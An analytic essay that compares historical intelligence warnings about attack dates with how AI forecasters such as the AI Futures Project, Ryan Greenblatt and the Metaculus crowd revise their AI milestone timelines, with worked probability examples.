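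India hid its preparations. Clark (2021) describes how scientists travelled to the Pokhran test site in small groups under false names and wore military fatigues to look like ordinary maintenance crews in satellite images. Indian officials also issued statements to reassure the United States. According to AFIO, Jeremiah gave successful concealment as much weight as the analysts' assumptions.

Better surveillance on the day of India's nuclear tests would have gained little time. Nuclear Weapon Archive, a reference site, reports that a US imagery analyst apparently noticed suspicious activity six hours before the tests and was waiting for someone to review his findings when India announced the tests. The BJP had declared its intention months earlier.

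Analysts can also apply their own view of what is sensible to just the timing of an action. In October 1950, as United Nations forces advanced rapidly through North Korea, US analysts concluded that China had missed the best time to intervene. In the week before first contact with Chinese troops on 26 October, the US warning committee reported an increasing probability that China had decided against open intervention. Grabo thinks China probably needed more time to prepare its forces, but acknowledges that she can't prove it.

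### Ukraine and 16 February 2022

American and British intelligence services warned their governments three months ahead that Russia would attack Ukraine, according to *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, published by the US Army War College. Russia's public statements about wanting to annex Ukrainian territory supported the warning. In mid-February 2022, news reports citing Western officials named 16 February as a possible day for the attack, but Russia invaded on 24 February.

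The reports named 16 February less than a week beforehand, so their eight-day error was longer than the notice they gave. The same error would have been very small in a forecast made three months ahead. Anyone who prepared only for 16 February and then relaxed would have been worse off than someone who had heard only that an attack was likely soon.

The cause of the error is unclear. Russia may have planned to attack on 16 February and postponed, as happened in 44% of Whaley's cases. Western analysts may instead have inferred the date from the state of Russian preparations, or Russia may have planted the date. Russian orders from before and after 16 February would help settle the question, as the German orders do for 1940.

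In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) argues against classifying warnings simply as successes or failures, and Ukraine is a good example of why. The intelligence services correctly predicted an invasion, and for a government deciding whether to send weapons or evacuate its embassy, that mattered far more than whether it would come on 16 or 24 February.

### Warnings that change the event

Commanders have sometimes rescheduled an attack because they believed the enemy had learned the date. A correct report of the date can therefore become wrong, especially if the government that receives it reacts openly.

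In late 1995, US agencies detected signs that India was preparing a nuclear test. American officials protested, using satellite images as evidence, and India halted the preparations, according to Clark. It isn't certain that the protest prevented a test, because documents Burr edited show that Washington didn't know whether India's prime minister had approved one. India also learned from the images what it needed to hide in 1998.

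In 1973 Zamir suggested that Israel might avert the war by making Egypt's plan public, according to The Times of Israel's *Mossad head warned*. Meir told the American ambassador that Egypt and Syria should know Israel was aware of their plans, but they attacked less than four hours later. Mobilising in response to the warning might also have provoked the Arab states into going to war. Zamir remembered a badly planned call-up exercise in 1959 that had led Egypt and Syria to call up their own reserves and ended two Israeli generals' careers.

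Oster's leaks probably did not cause Hitler's postponements, since the German orders repeatedly cite weather forecasts and once cite the railways. But a different leak did affect the plan, when the Belgians recovered German invasion plans after an aeroplane crash in January 1940. Stoddard writes that Hitler then decided to send most of his tanks through Sedan instead. The Belgians had not believed the captured plans, and the new route made the invasion more successful.

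When a warning prevents an attack, few people notice. Grabo points out in *Warning Intelligence* that it is rarely possible to prove that a good forecast averted a disaster. The public record therefore probably makes warning services look worse than they are. But a service can also claim credit for stopping an attack that nobody had planned. It can limit this confusion by giving two probabilities of an attack beforehand, one if the government keeps quiet and one if it publishes the warning.

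### Why reform doesn't prevent these failures

Political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising intelligence services cannot prevent such failures, because evidence is ambiguous, analysts are often torn between interpretations, and reforms lose their force over time. He added that many proposed remedies create new problems.

One such remedy is worst-case analysis, in which analysts treat a threatening deployment as preparation for attack unless they can show otherwise. Suppose 10 of every 100 crises end in an attack. Analysts who warn sparingly predict six of the ten and raise nine false alarms, so 40% of their warnings are right. With worst-case analysis, they might predict nine attacks but raise 45 false alarms. Only about 17% of their warnings would be right, and leaders might start to ignore them all.

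Another remedy is to have several agencies assess the same evidence. The Agranat Commission criticised Israel's reliance on a single agency, and a rival agency might have challenged the conception. But leaders still have to decide quickly which agency to believe. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel's chief of staff wanted a broad mobilisation while the defence minister wanted a partial one. Meir, who had no military experience, had to choose and sided with the chief of staff.

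India offers some support for the claim that reforms fade. The United States also failed to warn of India's first nuclear test, in 1974, and Richelson's *U.S. Intelligence and the Indian Bomb* describes the official explanations for the two failures as "strikingly similar". Jeremiah recommended bringing in outside experts to challenge analysts' assumptions, according to AFIO's *Intelligence Notes Issue 24*. This might help, but outside experts can share those assumptions.

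Betts blamed major failures mostly on leaders' psychology and said that leaders often dismiss correct estimates. That fits the Dutch in 1940 better than it fits Israel or India, where the intelligence services' own assessments were wrong. Under his argument, reform can still make failures rarer even if it can't eliminate them.

### What warning services give instead of a day

Grabo advises analysts to avoid naming a day and, if pressed, to give a range of dates when an attack is most likely. Analysts can also report how complete the preparations are, what the attacker still has to do and when its leaders will next decide. In November 1939, for example, an excellent warning would have been that Germany was preparing to attack, would not attack before the 19th and would review the date on the 13th.

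A range is more honest than a single date, but it costs the user more. Suppose a service gives a 60% chance of attack in the next 30 days, with each day equally likely. An army that stays on alert until the attack comes or the month ends will spend an average of 21 days on alert:

0.6 × 15.5 + 0.4 × 30 = 21.3

If being surprised would be as bad as 50 days of alert, the alert is worthwhile because it avoids an expected loss equivalent to 0.6 × 50 = 30 days of alert. If being surprised would be only as bad as 30 days of alert, the expected loss is equivalent to 18 days, and the army would do better to wait for stronger evidence. A correct warning of the exact day would require only one day of alert, which is why users keep asking for such warnings.

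Users can reduce the cost by preparing in stages. The Agranat Commission concluded that Israel's chief of staff should have recommended a partial call-up at the start of the week before the war and an extensive one on the morning of 5 October, even though Egypt's intentions were still unclear. Neither call-up required knowing the hour of the attack.

Warnings without a date also lose their effect when nothing happens. In October 1969 US analysts began forecasting a major North Vietnamese offensive in northern Laos. They repeated the forecast for eight weeks, then dropped it because readers had begun to question it. The analysts still thought it was right, so dropping it made their reports less accurate, though less annoying to read. They renewed the forecast in mid-January, and the offensive came in mid-February.

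Like an army that has completed its deployments, an AI developer with a finished model can launch with little further visible preparation. The leaked February date for DeepSeek's V4 may have been as genuine as Oster's November date. If a predicted launch day passes without a release, a forecaster should therefore check whether the developer still has the model and is still preparing to release it before concluding that the source was wrong.

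The comparison has limits. A developer usually wants publicity for its launch, so it has less reason to hide the date, and preparing too early for a new model costs far less than mobilizing an army. The reason for a delay can also matter more. Bad weather gave Hitler no reason to abandon his attack, but a failed safety test can persuade a developer not to release a model, as happened with GPT-6.1 Astra. A forecaster who learns of a delay for that reason should change the expected date and also raise the probability that the model is never released.

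## How forecasters revise their dates

If the event hasn't happened and nothing else has changed, a forecaster should move the predicted date later, even though doing so repeatedly can look like making excuses. How far the date should move depends on the shape of the original probability distribution.

### When nothing happens

Suppose four forecasters each give a 50% chance that AI will reach some milestone within 24 months. Twelve months later it hasn't, and they have learned nothing else.

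| Shape of the original forecast | Median moves later by | Chance of meeting the old median date |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard grows in proportion to the time waited | 3 months | 41% |
| Even spread over 48 months | 6 months | 33% |
| Constant hazard | 12 months | 29% |
| 20% chance of never, otherwise a constant hazard | 18 months | 28% |

With an even spread, the remaining probability covers 36 months, so the median is now 18 months away, in month 30 instead of month 24. Only 12 of those 36 months come before the old median date, so the chance of arrival by that date falls from 50% to 33%. With a constant hazard, the median is always 24 months away. The forecaster who allowed for "never" should raise that chance from 20% to 29% after the quiet year, which moves the median date later by more than a year.

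A forecaster therefore also needs a reason to leave a date unchanged. If the forecaster with the even spread still gives month 24 after the quiet year, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 must have raised the probability of arrival by that month from 33% back to 50%.

Most forecasters publish only a median date, so when they revise it, readers can't tell how much of the change is due to the passing of time. Publishing probabilities for two or three fixed dates would let readers work this out.

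### Two tests of revisions

A median should drift later for as long as the event fails to happen, so a run of later medians doesn't prove an error. The probability that the event happens by a fixed date has no such drift. In the constant-hazard example, there is a 29% chance that the milestone arrives in the first year, which raises the probability to 100%, and a 71% chance that it doesn't, which lowers the probability to 29%. The average is still 50%:

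0.29 × 100% + 0.71 × 29% = 50%

In 1987 the economist William Nordhaus proposed a test for forecasts of a fixed event, which is that earlier revisions should not predict later ones. If a forecaster who has just lowered a probability will probably lower it again next month, they should make the whole change now. Nordhaus found that forecasters often failed the test because they held on to their old views and revised in small steps in the same direction.

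Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin (2021) proposed a test of how much a forecast moves in total. It compares the movement with the uncertainty that the forecaster has got rid of:

average of Σ(pₜ − pₜ₋₁)² = average of [p₀(1 − p₀) − p_T(1 − p_T)]

Here p₀ is the first probability, pₜ is the probability after revision t, and p_T is the last one. Once the answer is known, p_T is 0 or 1 and the last term is zero. A forecast that starts at 50% should therefore have a total movement of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on average. More movement than that suggests the forecaster overreacts to news, and less suggests they underreact.

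One forecaster's path can't show whether the forecaster is erratic, because the formula holds only on average. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, hears one piece of news that moves the forecast to 90% or 10%, and then learns the answer. If the news pointed the right way, the movement is 0.4² + 0.1² = 0.17. If it was misleading, the movement is 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.97, and anyone who saw only that path would think the forecaster erratic. A calibrated forecaster gets misleading news one time in ten here, so the average is 0.9 × 0.17 + 0.1 × 0.97 = 0.25.

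The test needs many resolved questions with a series of probabilities for each. The large AI milestones haven't resolved, and the people forecasting them mostly publish medians, so nobody can yet apply the test properly to those milestones.

The formula also implies that uncertainty should shrink on average as evidence comes in. Around New Year 2026, a reader asked whether another year of data would narrow the forecast for an Automated Coder. An author at the AI Futures Project replied that in expectation it should, "or else we're messing something up", but that the forecast could easily widen. For example, if the milestone looks further away, it falls in years when computing power and staff numbers will be growing more slowly, so the probability spreads over a longer period.

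### The AI Futures Project's dates

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland have the best-documented series of revisions. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their past median forecasts up to January 2026, and the group's later updates continue the series.

| When stated | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 | AGI (for Lifland, "transformative AI") |
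| 2022, first seven months | 2029 | 2050 | AGI (for Lifland, probably still transformative AI) |
| December 2022 | 2027 | | AGI |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 | AGI |
| Around the end of 2024 | 2027 | 2032 | AGI |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | AGI (for Kokotajlo, an "intelligence explosion") |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | AGI |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | AGI |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | TED-AI |
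| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 | TED-AI |
| November 2026 | 2027 | 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher |

TED-AI stands for Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project treats its older AGI forecasts as forecasts of TED-AI, but the original statements varied in what they predicted. In November 2023, for example, Kokotajlo was forecasting when 99% of fully remote jobs would be automated. The April 2026 dates subtract "about 1.5 years", the amount by which the group said its TED-AI medians had moved.

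The bottom row can't be compared directly with the one above it, because a Superhuman AI Researcher only has to take over AI research and should arrive before TED-AI. Lifland and colleagues report that Kokotajlo had given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher arriving before 2029, and that all the authors now thought it likely in 2027. Thezvi's *Quickly, There’s No Time* reports that Lifland's own median had been about 2030. For TED-AI, the authors gave chances of 35% to 65% that it would arrive before 2028.

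Kokotajlo's median stayed at 2027 for about two years from December 2022. If he had assumed a constant hazard, two years without AGI would have moved it to 2029, so he must have either seen little chance of arrival before 2025 or taken the news of those years as evidence of faster progress. The first explanation could account for most of the stability, because if he had put only 5% on arrival in those two years, reaching the end of them without AGI would have lowered his probability of arrival by the old median date only from 50% to 47%.

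### What caused each change

| Change | Kind of cause | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland, 2060 to 2050 | New evidence | AI did much better than he expected on MATH and MMLU, two sets of exam-style questions |
| Kokotajlo, 2029 to 2027 | Unclear | The history mentions his joining OpenAI |
| Lifland, 2050 to 2038 | Probably new evidence | He forgets exactly, but suggests GPT-4 |
| Lifland, 2038 to 2035 | Other people's views | Time spent with people who had earlier dates |
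| Lifland, 2035 to 2032 | New model and evidence | An early version of the group's model, and high scores on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering |
| Kokotajlo, 2027 to 2028 | New model | An argument by Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic about the gaps between benchmarks and real work |
| Lifland, 2032 to 2031 | New model | Two versions gave 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder |
| Lifland, 2031 to 2033 | Corrected model and new evidence | Mistakes in the model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
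| Kokotajlo, 2028 to 2030 | Mostly new evidence | Progress was slower than in *AI 2027* |
| Lifland, 2033 to 2035 | New model | Early results from the AI Futures Model |
| Both, about 18 months earlier (April 2026) | New evidence, a new test suite and a lower requirement | Faster growth in time horizons, and the quality of Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Both, slightly earlier (August 2026) | New methods and a changed condition | Forecasts from coding speed-up and revenue, now assuming full speed |
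| Both, earlier (November 2026) | New evidence | METR's report on Anthropic |

Changes to the model account for as many of these revisions as news about AI does. It is reasonable to move a date after correcting a mistake in the model, but the correction also means that the earlier published date was less reliable than it looked. In April 2025, Lifland forecast the superhuman coder for 2030, later than either version of the model did, partly to allow for the possibility that the model was flawed or incomplete. The AI Futures Project's August 2026 update quotes him as glad he made that allowance.

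Lifland could easily have overreacted when he moved his date to 2035 in response to his contacts' views in mid-2024, because people who influence each other often rely on the same evidence. If his acquaintances had early dates because of GPT-4, and he had already moved his own date because of GPT-4, their opinions gave him little new information.

The authors took more care with the claims of AI company staff. In April 2026, they gave some weight to researchers who still expected AI research to be automated soon. They argued that if nobody at the companies had expected an Automated Coder by 2029, that would have been a good reason to doubt it, so the fact that some people did expect it must be evidence for it. This is sound, but the evidence is weak if a company would have some optimists on its staff whether or not an Automated Coder would arrive by then.

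The small overall change in the August update doesn't show that the authors learned little, because its revisions had opposing effects. The authors fixed an assumption that AI was not yet speeding up progress, which would have made the forecast too early. They also allowed for the time needed to train models with newly discovered methods, which makes a very fast advance after an Automated Coder less likely. But the new condition of assuming full speed removes possible delays, so on its own it would make the date earlier for any author who had previously included them.

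A change in the requirement is also hard to classify. Kokotajlo moved his date by roughly 18 months in April, and about six of those months came from lowering his time-horizon requirement. He lowered it because of the quality of Opus 4.6, which changed his view of how hard the milestone is as well as how close AI had come to it.

### Runs in the same direction

Leaving out January 2026, when his date hardly changed, Lifland moved his dates earlier five times in a row from 2021 to April 2025, later twice in 2025, and earlier three times in 2026. Predicting that each revision would go the same way as the last would have been right seven times out of nine. If each revision had been equally likely to go either way, there would be two or fewer reversals about 9% of the time.

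This is some evidence that Lifland moved too slowly, as Nordhaus found with other forecasters. There is also reason to suspect it because Lifland says that in 2021 he was discounting early dates, thinking that people interested in AI were biased towards them, and he may have dropped that discount only gradually. But the test is rough, because it uses medians instead of probabilities for a fixed date, the milestone changed along the way, and there were only ten revisions.

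Kokotajlo's dates also moved in runs, but his record is only partly independent evidence, because the two men work together and use the same model. Even so, their medians for AGI were three years apart in April 2025 and about four years apart a year later. A reader of the August update asked why colleagues with the same evidence weren't converging, and one of them agreed that it was somewhat concerning. In November both expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, so one outside report brought them closer together than many months of discussion had.

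### Greenblatt's revision after GPT-5

Forecasters can make a revision easy to check by giving their old and new probabilities for a fixed date, as Ryan Greenblatt did after GPT-5. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he lowered his probability that AI could fully automate AI research and development by the start of 2029 from about 25% to 15%, and by the start of 2033 from about 50% to 45%.

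He had thought it plausible that AI would reach a 50% time horizon of eight hours by then, thanks to much larger training runs. Instead, the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than in 2024 but with no very large jump. He expected a doubling time of about 170 days over the next two years, and set out what early automation would still need:

- AI would have to complete month-long tasks 80% of the time. He gave this about a 25% chance by the start of 2028, because it would require doublings every 96 days.
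- It would then have to automate research engineering, which he expected to take more than another year, and perhaps two.
- Automating the rest of AI research would take roughly another three to 18 months.

A reader who disagrees with one of these steps can change it and see how the date moves. Greenblatt did this with the steps on which he and Kokotajlo differed. He gave a 10–15% chance that accelerating growth would halve the average doubling time before AI could do month-long tasks, and thought Kokotajlo would say 35%.

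The passing of time explains little of the revision. If Greenblatt had started the year assuming a constant hazard, seven and a half months without full automation would have lowered his 25% to about 22%. He must have thought automation that soon was much less likely than a constant hazard implies, so the real effect was smaller. Lowering the probability from 25% to 15% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, so he thought the progress of 2025 was about half as likely if automation was coming by 2029 as if it wasn't.

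His median alone would have shown little of this revision. He moved ten percentage points of probability out of the period before 2029, putting five in the next four years and five in later dates. As a result, his median moved only slightly past the start of 2033, where it had been.

One commenter asked whether Greenblatt was reading too much into a single release, since OpenAI might have built GPT-5 to be cheap to run or to avoid alarming people, while continuing to develop stronger models. Greenblatt's argument relied on the trend for the whole year, not on GPT-5 alone. But the concern about hidden models was reasonable, because OpenAI already had an unreleased system that had performed at gold-medal level in the mathematical olympiad.

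Later measurements were on or ahead of his schedule. GPT-5's horizon on METR's current task suite was about three and a half hours, and doubling every 170 days from there would give a little over seven hours by February 2026. That month METR measured 12 hours for Opus 4.6, but about seven when it left out the tasks it had made public.

In a later post, Redwood Research reports that Greenblatt now expected faster progress than before and identified one of his mistakes. He had expected the gap in time horizon between easy-to-check software tasks and METR's suite to be about fourfold, not twentyfold. If thezvi is right that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, he still underestimated that year's speedup.

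Precise published figures can also make a forecaster's views look firmer than they are. A commenter who appears to be Greenblatt responded to the AI Futures Project's April update on the forum LessWrong by placing his dates between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's. He then checked his own numbers, moved to slightly later dates and wrote that his views "aren't that stable on reflection". If rethinking the same evidence can move a date by several months, readers shouldn't read much into a quarterly change of that size.

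### The Metaculus crowd

On Metaculus, the crowd's median date for "weakly general AI" moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, in the 11 months to late July 2026. The median was about 20 months away at the start of that period and about 25 months away at the end. Under a constant hazard, 11 months passing without the event would have moved the median 11 months later. With the probability spread evenly over time, it would have moved about five and a half months. The other five to ten months of the shift need another explanation.

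METR's time horizons grew quickly over the same period, so slow technical progress is not an obvious reason for the crowd's revision. The question's rules require a single system to pass several specified tests, so the date depends partly on whether anyone runs them, and the crowd may have become less confident that someone would. Different people may also have taken part. A crowd median has no single set of reasons behind it, so the causes of its changes are harder to identify than those of Greenblatt's revision.

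The crowd's median for the "first general AI system", a more demanding milestone, was steadier and stood at October 2032 in July 2026. Good news about AI could have offset the tendency to push the date back as time passed without such a system. But a forecaster who saw almost no chance of general AI within a year would have had little reason to move the date when it didn't arrive.

### Complaints about changing dates

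Some readers think that large revisions discredit a forecaster. One told the AI Futures Project that he trusted it somewhat less after its forecast moved from 2027 to 2031. He also objected to an author who admitted that the model clashed with his intuition but moved his date later anyway. "If you don't have confidence in your thoughts, why should I?" the reader asked. He wanted named forecasters to bet on small milestones that would soon prove them right or wrong.

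Part of the apparent delay came from comparing a mode, the most likely year, with a median. When the authors published *AI 2027*, 2027 was roughly their mode, while the later date was a median. A forecast with a long tail of late dates has a median later than its mode, so comparing the two creates an apparent delay even if nobody has changed their mind. The distinction was easy to miss. In the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the authors had tried to write what they thought most likely, and that people could debate whether this meant the median or the mode.

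One of the authors replied that their medians were already later than 2027 when they published the scenario. The group also blamed several newspapers for making the same comparison, though it accepted that it hadn't reported the old medians very prominently. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for AGI still moved from about mid-2028 to December 2030, a delay of 29 months in nine months. A constant hazard would explain only nine months of that delay.

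The reader's request for smaller milestones was good, and the group partly met it about a month later by grading the 2025 predictions in *AI 2027*. His complaint about intuition also looks better in hindsight, because the forecast dates moved earlier again in April. But trusting a tested model over a hunch is often wise, and one reversal doesn't show that the author was wrong to do so.

The opposite complaint is that forecasters revise too late. Thezvi wrote in November that many of the new, earlier dates looked like people "fixing their failure to update previously", because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid internal progress for months. By Nordhaus's test, forecasters who could have predicted METR's findings from public evidence should have moved their dates beforehand.

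The charge is partly fair. About six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its safety document for Claude Opus 5.5, and a forecaster could have revised then. But that document came out after the group's August update, so the group could not have used it to set the August dates. Forecasters also had reason to discount what companies said about themselves, and an outside investigation was stronger evidence than another company statement.

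Whether a result should change a forecaster's date also depends on how they relate such results to the date. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters had expected somewhat higher benchmark scores than AI achieved, but argued that as a group they shouldn't revise much. People who expected human-level AI before 2030 had tended to predict higher scores, so they had more reason to reconsider. Someone who expects it much later because they think benchmarks are weak evidence about real work can reasonably keep the same date after getting a score wrong.

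Naam thinks forecasters should now move their dates later because he sees a growing gap between benchmark results and real work at OpenAI and Google. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it hadn't published any in comparable detail, while the AI Futures authors relied mainly on METR's study of Anthropic. The two sides are therefore basing their revisions partly on evidence about different companies. Comparable measurements from all three would help show whether Anthropic is ahead or the methods disagree.

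### Revisions after the holds of autumn 2026

The November AI Futures update moved its dates earlier, even though OpenAI had already paused training and cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra. The forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown, so they leave out the effects of such decisions. Anthropic announced its training delay 20 days after the update.

The dates moved mostly because of a disclosure. METR spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic and found that three recent unreleased models were behind the faster progress, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The first model finished training in July, the second in August or September, and the third in September or October. When the group updated its forecast in mid-August, the July model was secret, but outsiders could in principle have learned about it. The other two were probably unfinished,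 so nobody could yet have measured them.

A revision this large requires strong evidence. Suppose Lifland had given a 15% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher by the end of 2027, which is plausible for someone with a median around 2030, and that he now gives 55%. He would need evidence that was about seven times as likely if the milestone was coming by then as if it wasn't.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) describes a roughly twofold increase in the pace of progress. METR was confident that a faster expansion of training compute had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of it. Outsiders can't judge how strong the evidence was, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, according to METR. Some of the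 published evidence is weak. Employees who used Anthropic's best internal model said in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, far more than the pace of progress increased.

Other forecasters changed their dates less. Thezvi put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worried that some people were overreacting. He also wrote that a pause or an agreement to slow down would delay the dates, but he didn't say by how much.

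Even a short hold could matter to a forecast for a particular year. If a forecaster gives a 60% chance of the milestone in 2027 at full speed, spread evenly over the year, each month accounts for five percentage points. A hold that delayed all the leading developers by three months would then cut the chance to 45%. The milestone would go from more likely than not in 2027 to less likely than not, without any new evidence about what AI can do.
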